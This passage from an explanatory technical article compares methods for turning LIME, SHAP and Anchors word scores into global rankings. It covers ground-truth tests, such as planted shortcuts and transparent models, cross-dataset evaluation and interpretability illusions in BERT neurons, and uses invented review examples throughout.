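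Ahern and colleagues tested NormLIME on images of handwritten digits. In 83 completed questionnaires, people chose its explanations 939 times, compared with 438 for LIME and 283 for two other methods combined. Participants judged which picture best highlighted the pixels that distinguish a digit, so their choices show that people found the explanations convincing but are weaker evidence that the network used those pixels.

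Their article describes a word's importance in SP-LIME as the square root of the sum of its squared scores, which differs from the original formula and can change the ranking. For the 100 product reviews, the article's version would rank "broken" first at 11.2, ahead of "refund" and "great", which tie at 9.5.

### Counting anchors

Anchors, a later method from the inventors of LIME, gives a yes-or-no answer instead of a score. A word is an anchor of a text if the classifier's decision stays the same with high probability when the word remains in place and other words change at random. Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, turn these answers into global rankings. For the texts that the classifier assigns to class $c$, let $A^+$ be the number of times a word occurs as an anchor and $A^-$ the number of times it occurs without being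 one. They compare, among others, these three scores:

$$\sqrt{A^+},\qquad \frac{A^+}{A^++A^-},\qquad \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\frac{A^+}{\sum A^+}-\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}-1\right)\frac{A^-}{\sum A^-}.$$

The square root carries over SP-LIME's rule and the ratio carries over the mean per occurrence. Mor and colleagues derived the last formula from a model in which a detected anchor is genuine with probability $\alpha$, which they set to 0.5. The sums run over all words. The formula rewards a word for making up a large share of all anchors and penalises it for making up a large share of all other words. Invented counts for a larger set of product reviews, with 1,000 anchors and 10,000 other words in total, show how far the three can diverge:

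| Word | Anchor | Not an anchor | Square root | Ratio | Model-based score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 36 | 864 | 6.0 | 0.04 | −0.014 |
| broken | 25 | 5 | 5.0 | 0.83 | 0.050 |
| hinge | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.002 |

Each score ranks a different word first. Mor and colleagues saw the same pattern in Amazon toy reviews. The square-root score's top ten words for genuine reviews included "not", "it" and "the", while the ratio score's top ten included "narrower", "tipping" and "mouths". Their own formula still listed "not" and "it", but also "broke", "waste" and "disappointment".

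To check the words from their formula, they added short sentences containing those words to reviews of the opposite class. Adding "It is just a small item." reduced the classifier's accuracy by 60%, compared with 8% when "usual" replaced "small".

### Which rule works best?

Researchers usually compare rankings by deleting the highly ranked words and measuring how far the probability of the predicted class falls. Van der Linden and colleagues found that choosing words by SP-LIME's importance worked only slightly better than choosing them at random. The mean per occurrence did best on review sentences from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp, and the rule that allows for several classes did best on newsgroup posts with 20 subjects. *Explaining word embeddings with perfect fidelity* (2024) reports a similar gap for a classifier that predicts the impact of research from abstracts. The mean scored 0.48 on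 its summary measure and SP-LIME's importance scored 0.26, where higher is better.

Mor and colleagues found the opposite. In their experiments, the ratio did worst, while the square root did about as well as their own formula. The results probably differ because of how the words were deleted. Van der Linden and colleagues delete the highest-ranked words in each text, whereas Mor and colleagues delete only the top 20 words on the global list, so a text without any of them stays unchanged. A rare word may be decisive in the few texts that contain it, but deleting it barely changes the average over thousands of texts.

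Both tests delete words from the texts that produced the ranking, so neither can show that the ranking has missed a word those texts don't contain. If the texts are film reviews without "refund", there is no "refund" to delete, and a ranking that omits the word scores no worse.

### The same classifier, explained with film reviews

Suppose the analyst has no product reviews and explains the shop classifier with 100 invented film reviews. "Great" occurs in 40 of them, "boring" in 30 and "plot" in 60. The last column of the table shows the SHAP results with the 100 product reviews as background data.

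| Word | Film reviews with the word | Sum, by deletion | Mean per occurrence, by deletion | Mean absolute SHAP score with product background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 40 | 60 | 1.5 | 0.72 |
| boring | 30 | 15 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| plot | 60 | 6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| broken | 0 | none | none | 0.50 |
| sturdy | 0 | none | none | 0.40 |
| refund | 0 | none | none | 0.30 |

With deletion, the three words with the largest weights disappear from the ranking. Averaging per occurrence cannot restore them, because "refund" has no occurrences to average over. The ranking still looks plausible, because "great" and "boring" are words one would expect an opinion classifier to use.

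With background data, the missing words return. If a share $q_j$ of the explanation texts and a share $p_j$ of the background texts contain word $j$, the rule for SHAP scores in linear classifiers gives a mean absolute score of

$$|w_j|\,\bigl[q_j(1-p_j)+(1-q_j)\,p_j\bigr].$$

For "great", both shares are 0.4, so the score is 1.5 × (0.24 + 0.24) = 0.72. When no explanation text contains a word, $q_j$ is zero and the formula reduces to $|w_j|\,p_j$. "Broken" therefore gets 2.5 × 0.20 = 0.50, which is its sum from the product reviews, 50, divided by 100. The same holds for "sturdy" and "refund".

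The film reviews did not affect these three scores, because any other 100 texts without the words would have produced the same figures. Using film reviews as the background would have produced zeros. The scores also depend on how often each word appears in the product reviews, so "refund" still ranks below "broken" and "sturdy". An analyst who has product reviews to use as background could explain those reviews directly and average each word's scores over its occurrences, which would recover the true order of the four words they contain.

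SHAP's logistic regression example avoids the problem because its background is the classifier's training reviews, and the vocabulary includes only words that occur in at least ten of them. When the background includes all the training reviews, every word in the vocabulary has an average above zero.

### A ceiling on what the ranking can recover

The film reviews illustrate a general limit on rankings built from deletion-based scores. Let $F$ be the set of ground-truth features, the words that the classifier is known to use, and let $V(X)$ be the set of words that occur at least once in the explanation texts $X$. Coverage is the share of ground-truth features that the texts contain:

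$$\text{coverage}=\frac{|F\cap V(X)|}{|F|}.$$

Under deletion, only words in $V(X)$ can receive a local score. A global ranking combines local scores, so the set $T$ of words it lists must also lie within $V(X)$. Every ground-truth feature in $T$ is then one of those in $V(X)$, and it follows that

$$\frac{|F\cap T|}{|F|}\le\frac{|F\cap V(X)|}{|F|}.$$

Under every rule above, the share of ground-truth features that the ranking recovers cannot exceed coverage, provided that the ranking leaves out words with a score of zero. Otherwise "refund" could enter the ranking by chance, tied with thousands of words that the classifier ignores. If the features include phrases, coverage must also count phrases that deleting words can create.

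The ceiling also applies to aggregated Anchors. Anchors fills gaps in a text with words suggested by a language model, so its queries can contain "refund" even if the text does not. But it tests only the text's own words as anchors, and Mor and colleagues define global scores only for words that occur in the collection.

If all six of the shop classifier's words count as ground-truth features, coverage is 4/6, or 67%, for the product reviews and 3/6, or 50%, for the film reviews. If only the four heaviest count, the figures are 100% and 25%. The ceiling on what a ranking can recover therefore depends on which features the analyst counts. A ranking may also fall well short of that ceiling, because a list of the top two words from the film reviews can recover at most two of the six features, and errors in the local scores can push real features off the list.

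Ribeiro and colleagues also use the word "coverage", for the total $c(V)$ that SP-LIME maximises, but they measure it against the words in the supplied explanations. If "Great cast but boring plot" is one of the 100 film reviews, SP-LIME can pick it alone and reach the highest possible total, 7.7 + 3.9 + 2.4 = 14.1, because that review contains all three words that have any importance in the explanations. Coverage is then complete by SP-LIME's measure even though half of the classifier's features are missing.

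For texts drawn at random from a large collection, it is possible to work out how coverage grows with their number. If a share $p_j$ of the collection contains feature $j$, the expected coverage of $n$ texts is

$$\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{j\in F}\bigl[1-(1-p_j)^n\bigr].$$

SHAP's tutorial on classifying film reviews draws its summary charts from 20 reviews, each cut to 500 characters. A sample of 20 texts has a 64% chance of including a word that occurs in 5% of the collection, but only an 18% chance for a word that occurs in 1%. With 1,000 texts, the number Chen and Ji used, the 1% word is almost certain to appear.

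More texts help only if $p_j$ is above zero. If 10% of product reviews contain "refund" (an invented rate), adding ten of them to a million film reviews that lack the word gives it a 65% chance of appearing at least once. Even then, summing the scores would rank "refund" far below "great", which would have scores from hundreds of thousands of film reviews.

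## How can we know which words a classifier really uses?

We can measure how many of a classifier's ground-truth features a ranking recovers only if we know what those features are. For the invented shop classifier, they are the six words with a weight. A neural network has no such list, so researchers have found other ways to establish the ground truth. Some read the coefficients of simple models, and some build models from parts they can inspect. Others plant clues in training data or splice documents together.

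### Important to the model or to the task

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of ground truth. It can mean the features that really determine the label in the process behind the data, or the features that influence the model's output, even if they are spurious.

A model can use a variable that does not contain the signal it predicts. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions* describes two measurements, $x_1=s+d$ and $x_2=d$, where $s$ is the signal and $d$ is a disturbance. The model $x_1-x_2$ recovers the signal exactly, and it gives $x_2$ a weight of −1. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) criticises LIME and SHAP for crediting variables like $x_2$. That criticism is fair if the user wants to know what predicts the signal. But if the user wants to know what the classifier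 has learned, crediting $x_2$ is correct, because any change in $x_2$ changes the model's output.

### Why human highlights are the wrong standard

Some datasets come with rationales, which are words that people highlighted as the reasons for a label. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn against grading an explainer by how well it matches these rationales. They distinguish plausibility, or how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who already understood the model would not need one. Rationales also reflect what a model should do, whereas an explainer must account for the model's mistakes too.

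*Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) describes a collection of newsgroup posts in which the surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times, 11 of them in the electronics group. A classifier has probably learned the name as a sign of electronics. One explainer highlighted it but the human annotator did not, so comparing the two would penalise the explainer for what was probably a correct answer.

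Even an explanation that helps people may be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn from the highlights which predictions to trust, but they would learn nothing about how the model made those predictions.

*EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) measured the two properties separately for eight explainers on a classifier of film reviews. SHAP matched human rationales best, but DeepLIFT, which passes scores backwards through the network, did best overall on faithfulness. The faithfulness scores come from disturbing or removing highlighted words and watching the output, so they are only indirect evidence of what the classifier uses.

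### Reading the answer from a transparent model

Researchers can calculate which words a classifier really uses if the model is transparent. Naylor, French and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff*, trained a logistic regression to predict from admission notes whether a patient would die in hospital. A logistic regression is a linear classifier that outputs probabilities. They then compared the true contributions of the words in one note with the explanations from LIME and SHAP. SHAP's list of top features differed from the true list only in including "coumadin", a blood thinner, instead of the placeholder that stood for numbers. LIME's list shared only "intubated" and the word stem "unrespons" with the true list.

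One note is weak evidence, although the researchers report a similar pattern for a second transparent model. They also tested infidelity, a popular measure that needs no ground truth. It adds random noise to the input and measures the error in how the explanation accounts for the change in output, so lower is better. For the logistic regression, the true explanation scored 0.00192, between SHAP at 0.00184 and LIME at 0.00195. For the second model, the true explanation scored worse than both. Infidelity is therefore a poor substitute for ground truth, because it can rate an approximation above the exact explanation.

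Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, criticise earlier studies for comparing scores directly with coefficients, because a correct SHAP score is not a coefficient. They correct for the difference by adding the feature's average contribution in the background data back to its score. In the earlier "refund" example, adding −0.3 to the SHAP score of −2.7 restores the weight of −3.0.

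They tested explainers on models whose output is a sum of separate parts,

$$F(x)=\sum_j f_j(x_{D_j}),$$

where each part $f_j$ depends only on a small set of features $D_j$. The parts may be curves or small neural networks, but the contribution of each part is still known exactly. If a part uses two features jointly, the researchers compare the combined contributions of the whole group. In the invented review "Never broke", for example, "never" contributes −0.4, "broke" −2.0 and the combination 3.4, which makes 1.0. SHAP's scores of 1.3 and −0.3 also add up to 1.0 and would pass. But so would any other two scores with the same sum, so the test cannot show whether SHAP divided the credit correctly.

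The next table gives the results on real datasets as cosine distances, which are 0 when two sets of contributions are proportional and 1 when they are unrelated. The additive models are sums of smooth curves.

| Data | Model | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | Additive model | 0.709 | 0.001 |
| House prices | Neural network | 0.182 | 0.001 |
| Criminal reoffending | Additive model | 0.781 | 0.000 |
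| Criminal reoffending | Neural network | 0.062 | 0.001 |
| Credit risk | Additive model | 0.949 | 0.003 |
| Credit risk | Neural network | 0.193 | 0.001 |
| Handwritten digits | Neural network | 0.253 | 0.049 |

SHAP was close to perfect on everything except the digits. But on 2,000 artificial models, every explainer's errors grew with the number of features and with the number and complexity of their interactions. None of the data was text. LIME creates variants of a text by deleting words, but it varies numerical data differently, so its poor results may not carry over to text.

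A later check supports SHAP's result for linear models. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared Kernel SHAP's values for a logistic regression with those from the exact formula. In log-odds, the two sets of values had a correlation of 1.000 and differed by less than 0.000005.

Researchers can test an opaque network by changing its input and recording how the output changes, but the result depends on the change they choose. In one test by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, a feature's true importance was the drop in a network's output when the feature's value fell by one of 100 small steps. The gradient, or slope, measures almost the same thing, and it scored 0.98 out of 1. Kernel SHAP scored 0.60 and LIME 0.56, but the researchers had set both to replace values with zero, which is a much larger change. Their low scores may therefore reflect the difference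 in the size of the change as well as errors in the explanations.

### Planting a shortcut and checking that the model learned it

Results for transparent models may not hold for the networks people use. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by planting a clue in the training data of an ordinary network.

In the simplest version, the clue is one of two invented tokens that appear nowhere in the original data. The researchers copy random texts from a real dataset, insert one of the tokens into each and set the label according to the token, whatever the text says. They add these copies to the original data, which makes the dataset 20% larger, and train a network on the mixture. They train a second network of the same design on the original data alone.

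Both networks then classify new texts that all contain a planted token. If the network trained on mixed data gets nearly all of them right, it has learned the shortcut. If the network trained on the original data does no better than chance, nothing else in the texts reveals the label. Two types of network passed both checks. With BERT, the networks trained on mixed data scored at least 99.7% on these texts, and those trained on the original data scored 50%. Accuracy on the unmodified test data fell by an average of 0.6 percentage points at most.

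The researchers ran the explainers only after this, to see whether the planted tokens ranked highest. They also tried two harder shortcuts, one in which a token determines the label only if another special token is present, and one in which the order of two tokens determines the label. For these two, they also inserted single tokens into some of the ordinary texts without changing the labels, to make the network less likely to treat the altered texts as a different kind of text.

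The table shows the share of planted tokens among the top one or two words for BERT. LIME used 3,000 variants of each text, and "gradient" means the size of the gradient for each word.

| Dataset | Shortcut | LIME | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film-review sentences | One token | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| | Token in context | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| | Ordered pair | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Full film reviews | One token | 0.99 | 0.99 |
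| | Token in context | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| | Ordered pair | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Toxic comments | One token | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| | Token in context | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| | Ordered pair | 0.78 | 1.00 |

LIME found single-token shortcuts almost every time but often missed part of a two-token shortcut. These results are for a version of LIME that replaced words with the model's marker for unknown words, which on average worked better than deleting them. The gradient was less successful on LSTMs, an older type of network, where it found only about half of the tokens in the two-token shortcuts. The researchers did not test SHAP.

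This protocol gives strong evidence about a few words and almost none about the rest. BERT also classified ordinary film reviews with about 93% accuracy, so it must have learned many other words, and the planted tokens do not reveal which. The method can therefore show that an explainer missed a known feature, but it cannot list everything the classifier uses. *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2021) makes a related objection to another study with modified data, because a gain in accuracy shows that a feature matters but measures only indirectly how much.

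The planted tokens were also unusually easy to learn, because they predicted the label perfectly. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) criticises earlier studies for testing only such extreme cases. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) varied how strongly the shortcut was linked to the label, and measured SHAP scores on 100 Yelp reviews. The planted words' scores fell as the link weakened. A faithful explainer should show this drop if the classifier relies on the words less, but lower scores also make weaker shortcuts easier to overlook in a ranking. All 100 reviews contained the shortcut, so the study did not test texts that lack it.

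### Splicing documents together

Poerner and colleagues tested explainers on ordinary classifiers without planting anything. They shuffled the sentences of their test documents, joined them ten at a time and ran the classifier on each hybrid document. If the classifier assigned a hybrid to the electronics group, for example, the explainer scored a hit if its top-ranked word came from an electronics post.

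They tested five networks on posts from 20 newsgroups and five on positive and negative Yelp reviews. A variant of LIME that queries the classifier with short runs of words scored between 0.83 and 0.89 on the newsgroups, where picking a word at random scored about 0.2. On Yelp it scored between 0.91 and 0.94, but random picks scored between 0.66 and 0.70 because, with only two classes, many sentences in a hybrid come from the right class by chance.

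A hit shows that the top word came from a suitable document, but not that the classifier uses that word. An explainer can also be right and still score a miss. If the shop classifier rates a hybrid as positive because of "great", but the word comes from the complaint "Great price but arrived broken", an explainer that picks "great" scores a miss. Poerner and colleagues acknowledge that positive reviews can contain negative passages. They consider the scores suitable for comparing explainers but advise against taking the absolute values too seriously.

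Grammar allows a more precise test. A model predicting whether the next verb is singular or plural should rely on the subject, so the subject should get the highest score. The LIME variant picked the subject in 62% to 67% of correctly predicted cases, no better than always choosing the last word before the verb. The researchers had expected it to do poorly because its short queries often separate the subject from the verb. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) has since released a dataset of real sentences for this kind of test. But the subject is not always the only clue. In "few if any events in history", "few" also points to a plural verb.

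### How the measure changes the verdict

Even with a full list of true features, there are several ways to compare it with a ranking. Let $T_k$ be the explainer's top $k$ words and $F$ the set of true words. Three common measures are

$$\text{precision at }k=\frac{|T_k\cap F|}{k},\qquad \text{recall at }k=\frac{|T_k\cap F|}{|F|},\qquad \text{Jaccard}=\frac{|T_k\cap F|}{|T_k\cup F|}.$$

Precision is the share of the $k$ places that hold a true word, and recall is the share of true words that appear in those places. The Jaccard index divides the number of words on both lists by the number on at least one, so wrong words and missing words both lower it.

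If $F$ contains exactly the $k$ words with the largest weights, precision and recall are equal. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) uses this version of the measure, called feature agreement, to compare two explainers. The next table shows feature agreement for the invented shop classifier and the two rankings by summed scores. The ranking from the product reviews is "great", "broken", "sturdy", "refund", and the one from the film reviews is "great", "boring", "plot". If a ranking has fewer than $k$ words, the empty places count as misses.

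| $k$ | True word added at this step | Matches, product reviews | Matches, film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | refund | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| 2 | broken | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| 3 | sturdy | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 4 | great | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 5 | boring | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 6 | plot | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

At $k=4$, the product reviews give a perfect result and the film reviews a poor one. The two rankings are equally bad at $k=1$ and almost equally good at $k=6$.

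The choice of $k$ has changed the outcome of real comparisons too. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) compared six explainers with one another and with human highlights. With a fixed $k$, LIME, SHAP and one gradient method did best on most comparisons, but their advantage disappeared when $k$ varied with the number of peaks in each explanation's scores. Agreement also tends to rise as $k$ approaches the length of the sentence, because two lists that include every word must match.

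A further option is to compare the order of the words. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. Without ties, it is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of word $i$ and $n$ is the number of words. In the product-review ranking, "refund" and "great" have swapped first and fourth place, so each has a difference of 3, and $\rho=1-\frac{6\times 18}{4\times 15}=-0.8$. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) also describes rank agreement, which counts only the top words that hold the same position on both lists.

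| Measure | Product reviews | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Precision at 1, with the four heaviest words as $F$ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Recall at 4, same $F$ | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Jaccard at 4, same $F$ | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Rank agreement at 4, as a share | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Spearman, only words with a score | −0.80 | 1.00 |
| Spearman, all six words, missing ones scored zero | 0.46 | −0.70 |

Both rankings are perfect by the first measure, because "great" is among the four heaviest words. In the first Spearman row, the film reviews are far ahead because they rank "great", "boring" and "plot" in the right order and the calculation leaves out the three words they missed. When those words are counted as tied at zero, the film reviews fall behind.

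A real explainer can also rank best or worst depending on the measure. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested six methods on silhouettes of birds. LIME came last in how closely its scores matched the true importance of each part, with 0.29 out of 1, but first in separating important areas from randomly chosen ones, with 0.93.

To detect missing words, an analyst should fix the list of true words before running the explainer and count every absent word as a miss. Recall at 4 does this for the shop classifier and clearly separates the two sets of reviews. But it ignores order, so the product reviews get a perfect score even though "refund" comes last in their ranking.

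## What happens when the texts come from another dataset?

The ranking for the invented shop classifier recovered all four of its most heavily weighted words when the texts were product reviews, but only one when they were film reviews. The classifier and the list of true words were the same both times, so the difference came from the texts. In a cross-dataset test, the analyst makes this comparison deliberately, using two datasets and a classifier whose ground-truth features they know.

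### The steps of the test

For two datasets, A and B, the test runs as follows:

1. Train a classifier on A and leave it unchanged from then on.
2. List its ground-truth features.
3. Run the explainer on texts from A that the classifier did not see in training. Combine the scores into a global ranking and measure its agreement with the list. This is the matched condition.
4. Do the same with texts from B. This is the swapped condition.
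5. Subtract the swapped agreement from the matched agreement.
6. Train a second classifier on B, list its features, and repeat steps 3 to 5 with A and B exchanged.

Researchers have long used the first half of the test. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes how Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to transparent models such as logistic regression and compared the results with the models' own explanations. A good match shows that LIME can recover the words a classifier uses when the texts contain them. The swapped condition adds texts that may not contain those words.

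The first direction does not use the labels in B. The explainer needs only the classifier's outputs, and the list of features comes from the classifier itself. B can therefore be about a different subject, and step 4 works even if B has no labels.

This test differs from the more common practice of measuring a classifier's accuracy on new data. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) follows that practice, training detectors of AI-written text on one benchmark and testing them on another, and uses SHAP to compare which features they rely on in each. Accuracy shows whether the features a classifier learned still predict the right label, while agreement shows whether an explainer can find those features. Either can fall without the other. For example, the shop classifier might label most film reviews correctly from "great" and "boring" alone, while the ranking misses "refund", "broken"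 and "sturdy".

The detectors also work with linguistic measurements instead of individual words. Every text has an average sentence length, for example, so a change of dataset can't remove that measurement from an explanation the way it removes "refund".

### What has to stay the same

The difference between the two conditions is informative only if the texts are all that changed, so the classifier in particular should stay fixed. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025), which compares language models' explanations with the word weights of simpler classifiers, warns that training a logistic regression on a different dataset may shift its weights. A word that signals a positive text in one collection may be neutral or rare in another. If an analyst retrained the shop classifier on film reviews before explaining them, the true list would change along with the texts, and the result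 would no longer show what film reviews reveal about the original classifier.

The list must also describe the classifier, not just its training data. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) illustrates the difference with MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The odds of a contradiction label are 2.86 times as high when a pair contains "never", but this does not show that a model trained on MNLI uses the word.

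To test whether a model relied on a suspicious pattern, the researchers had a language model make small edits that removed the pattern but kept the meaning, and measured whether the probability of the associated label fell. Nine of ten patterns passed this test for BERT, but only six passed for RoBERTa, a closely related model. RoBERTa was unaffected by patterns that BERT used to predict contradictions, although both had learned from the same data. Judging an explainer against a list based on the data alone would have penalized it for leaving out patterns that RoBERTa ignores.

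Two samples with the same number of texts can contain very different amounts of text. *Cross-Domain Faithfulness Evaluation of SHAP and Attention-Based Explanations in Transformer NLP Models* (Firmawan and Darnoto, 2026) uses film reviews averaging 231 tokens (words or pieces of words) and Twitter posts averaging 21. A thousand reviews would contain about 231,000 tokens and a thousand posts only 21,000, so a rare word has far more chances to appear in the reviews. LIME also scores only ten words per text by default, which is about half of a typical post but a small part of a typical review. An analyst can reduce both problems by matching the total length of the two samples and letting LIME score every word.

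The rule for combining a word's scores can change agreement even when the texts stay the same. For the product reviews, ranking words by summed score puts only one of the shop classifier's two most heavily weighted words in the top two, while ranking them by mean score per occurrence puts both there. An analyst who used the mean for one dataset and the sum for the other could therefore find a large drop in agreement even if the two datasets were identical.

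Language models split many words into pieces, and SHAP may score each piece separately, so the analyst also has to choose how to combine those scores. Havaldar and colleagues add up the scores of a word's pieces within a text and then take the absolute value. If a model splits "refund" into "ref" and "und", with scores of −2.0 and +0.5, adding first gives the word a score of 1.5, while taking absolute values first gives it 2.5. Either rule allows a comparison as long as the analyst uses the same one in both conditions.

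For versions of SHAP that use background data, the choice of background can determine the result. SHAP found all four of the shop classifier's heaviest words in the film reviews when the background was product reviews, so the test would show no drop in the number found. It found only one of the four when the background was film reviews.

Both designs are legitimate, but they measure different things. The first keeps the explainer's settings constant, as an experiment normally should. The second shows what an analyst would find without access to texts from A, as is often the case in practice. A SHAP result means little unless the analyst states which background was used.

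### Why the test runs in both directions

Suppose the analyst also trains a classifier on film reviews. The next table shows its invented weights and the sums of its absolute scores on 100 film reviews and 100 product reviews. As before, the explainer deletes words and works with log-odds, and no review repeats a word.

| Word | Weight in the film classifier | Film reviews with the word | Sum, film reviews | Product reviews with the word | Sum, product reviews |
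|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| boring | −2.5 | 30 | 75 | 0 | none |
| superb | +2.2 | 10 | 22 | 5 | 11 |
| slow | −1.8 | 15 | 27 | 10 | 18 |
| great | +1.5 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| cheap | −0.4 | 5 | 2 | 20 | 8 |
| plot | −0.2 | 60 | 12 | 0 | none |

With film reviews, the top four words are "boring", "great", "slow" and "superb", which are also the four heaviest. With product reviews, "boring" disappears and "cheap" takes the free place, although the classifier hardly uses it. Recall at 4, the share of the four heaviest words that appear among the top four, gives these results for both classifiers:

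| Classifier | Explained with product reviews | Explained with film reviews | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 1.00 (matched) | 0.25 (swapped) | 0.75 |
| Film | 0.75 (swapped) | 1.00 (matched) | 0.25 |

Between product reviews and film reviews, the fall is three times as large in one direction as in the other. Product reviews contain both shopping terms such as "refund" and general words of praise such as "superb", but film reviews seldom contain the shopping terms. An analyst who tested only one direction could greatly overestimate or underestimate the fall.

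The second direction also shows that film reviews are not poor material for every classifier, since they produce perfect agreement for the film classifier. The shop classifier's 0.25 in the first direction left open the possibility that film reviews might be hard to explain for any classifier, perhaps because they are long or because critics like irony.

We can put this in a formula. Let $a_{ij}$ be the agreement for the classifier trained on dataset $i$ and explained with texts from dataset $j$. The average fall over both directions is

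$$\frac{1}{2}\bigl[(a_{AA}-a_{AB})+(a_{BB}-a_{BA})\bigr].$$

If texts from B lower agreement by the same amount for every classifier, they lower both $a_{AB}$ and $a_{BB}$. These have opposite signs in the formula, so that amount cancels out. If a classifier is equally hard to explain with either set of texts, the effect on agreement cancels within a single bracket. The formula leaves the advantage of explaining each classifier with its own kind of text, which is 0.50 in the example. This average does not show the difference between 0.75 and 0.25, so it should be reported alongside the two separate results.

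### One neuron, three apparent meanings

Changing the texts has also undermined conclusions about what happens inside a language model. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) asked whether individual neurons in BERT have meanings that people can recognise. The last layer of the version they used produces a row of 768 numbers for each sentence, and they treated each position in the row as a neuron. They fed BERT many sentences, sorted them by one neuron's value and read the top ten.

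Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton. A reader could easily have concluded that the neuron detects song titles. But in the same BERT model, the neuron's top sentences from Wikipedia described events on particular dates, including an air battle in 1940 and plans for a football stadium in 2006, and its top sentences from novels described characters taking something out of a briefcase or a pocket.

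To see how common this was, they used 624,712 sentences from four collections: the Quora questions, the Wikipedia passages, a random sample of Wikipedia and the novels. Two annotators looked for a shared property in sets of ten sentences. The annotators knew which collection a set came from, but not whether its sentences were the top ten or a random draw.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern |
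|---|---|
| Highest values for a neuron | 20 of 25 |
| Highest values for a random direction | 27 of 33 |
| At random | 4 of 29 |

A random direction mixes all 768 numbers arbitrarily, so there is little reason to expect it to represent a concept. Yet the top sentences for random directions had patterns as often as those for single neurons. The patterns also changed between datasets, and the researchers counted an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron. A clear pattern in one dataset was therefore weak evidence that the neuron encoded it.

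Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations. First, annotators sometimes make mistakes. Second, BERT places sentences with similar content close together, so the sentences that score highest in any direction are likely to resemble one another. Third, each collection occupies its own region of BERT's space of possible sentences. A simple linear classifier could tell with high accuracy which of the four collections a sentence came from, using only BERT's numbers for that sentence. The highest-scoring sentences in one collection therefore lie in a different region from those in another and are about different things.

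Some neurons do seem to track a word across datasets. The researchers also checked whether a word's frequency rises or falls steadily as a neuron's value increases. In the novels, it did so for 27.0% of the neuron-word pairs they examined, and in the Wikipedia passages for 22.7%. Only 5.9% showed the same trend in both collections, but that is more than the 3.1% or so we would expect if the trends in the two collections were unrelated.

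The shop classifier could produce such an illusion without any change in the model. Among product reviews, those with both "sturdy" and "great" would get the highest log-odds for "positive", and an analyst might conclude the classifier detects well-made goods. Among film reviews, those with "great" and "plot" but without "boring" would score highest, and the classifier would seem to detect good storytelling. Both descriptions fit the texts the analyst read, but they leave out "refund", the word with the largest weight.

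The BERT study, unlike the LIME and SHAP test, had no list of what the model really responds to, in this case neuron 221. It could show that the interpretations conflict, but it could not score any of them as right or wrong. It also ranked whole sentences and left people to find the pattern, whereas LIME and SHAP score words. A ranking of sentences always has a top ten, so an unsuitable dataset produces a new interpretation, but a ranking made by deleting words leaves out any word the texts don't contain.

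Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing interpretations on several datasets. In a later response, *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) started from a more varied collection, the Pile, which includes code, books and academic writing. They ran 10,000 of its texts through the language model GPT-2 to study neurons that help it predict a particular next word. For each neuron, they kept the 20 texts that activated it most and looked for the attention heads (parts of the model) that had triggered it.

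Varied texts helped to separate uses of the same word. One head activated the neuron for "number" in phrases like "peaked at number one", and another in phrases like "passport number". A collection of articles about pop charts would probably not have contained the second use.

Neo and colleagues then had GPT-4 describe when each head was active and predict its activity on new texts from the description alone. The average score for GPT-2 Large, a version with 774 million parameters, was 0.575, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The new texts came from a separate part of the Pile, so the test can detect a description that fits only the original 20 texts, but not one that holds throughout the Pile and fails on other datasets.

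### A corpus change with known answers

In *Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language with Language Models*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023) built the functions they were explaining, so they could check their explanations. Their method, SASC (Summarize and Score), describes in a short phrase what makes a function of text return high values. The function can be, for instance, a neuron or a model of how part of the brain responds to language.

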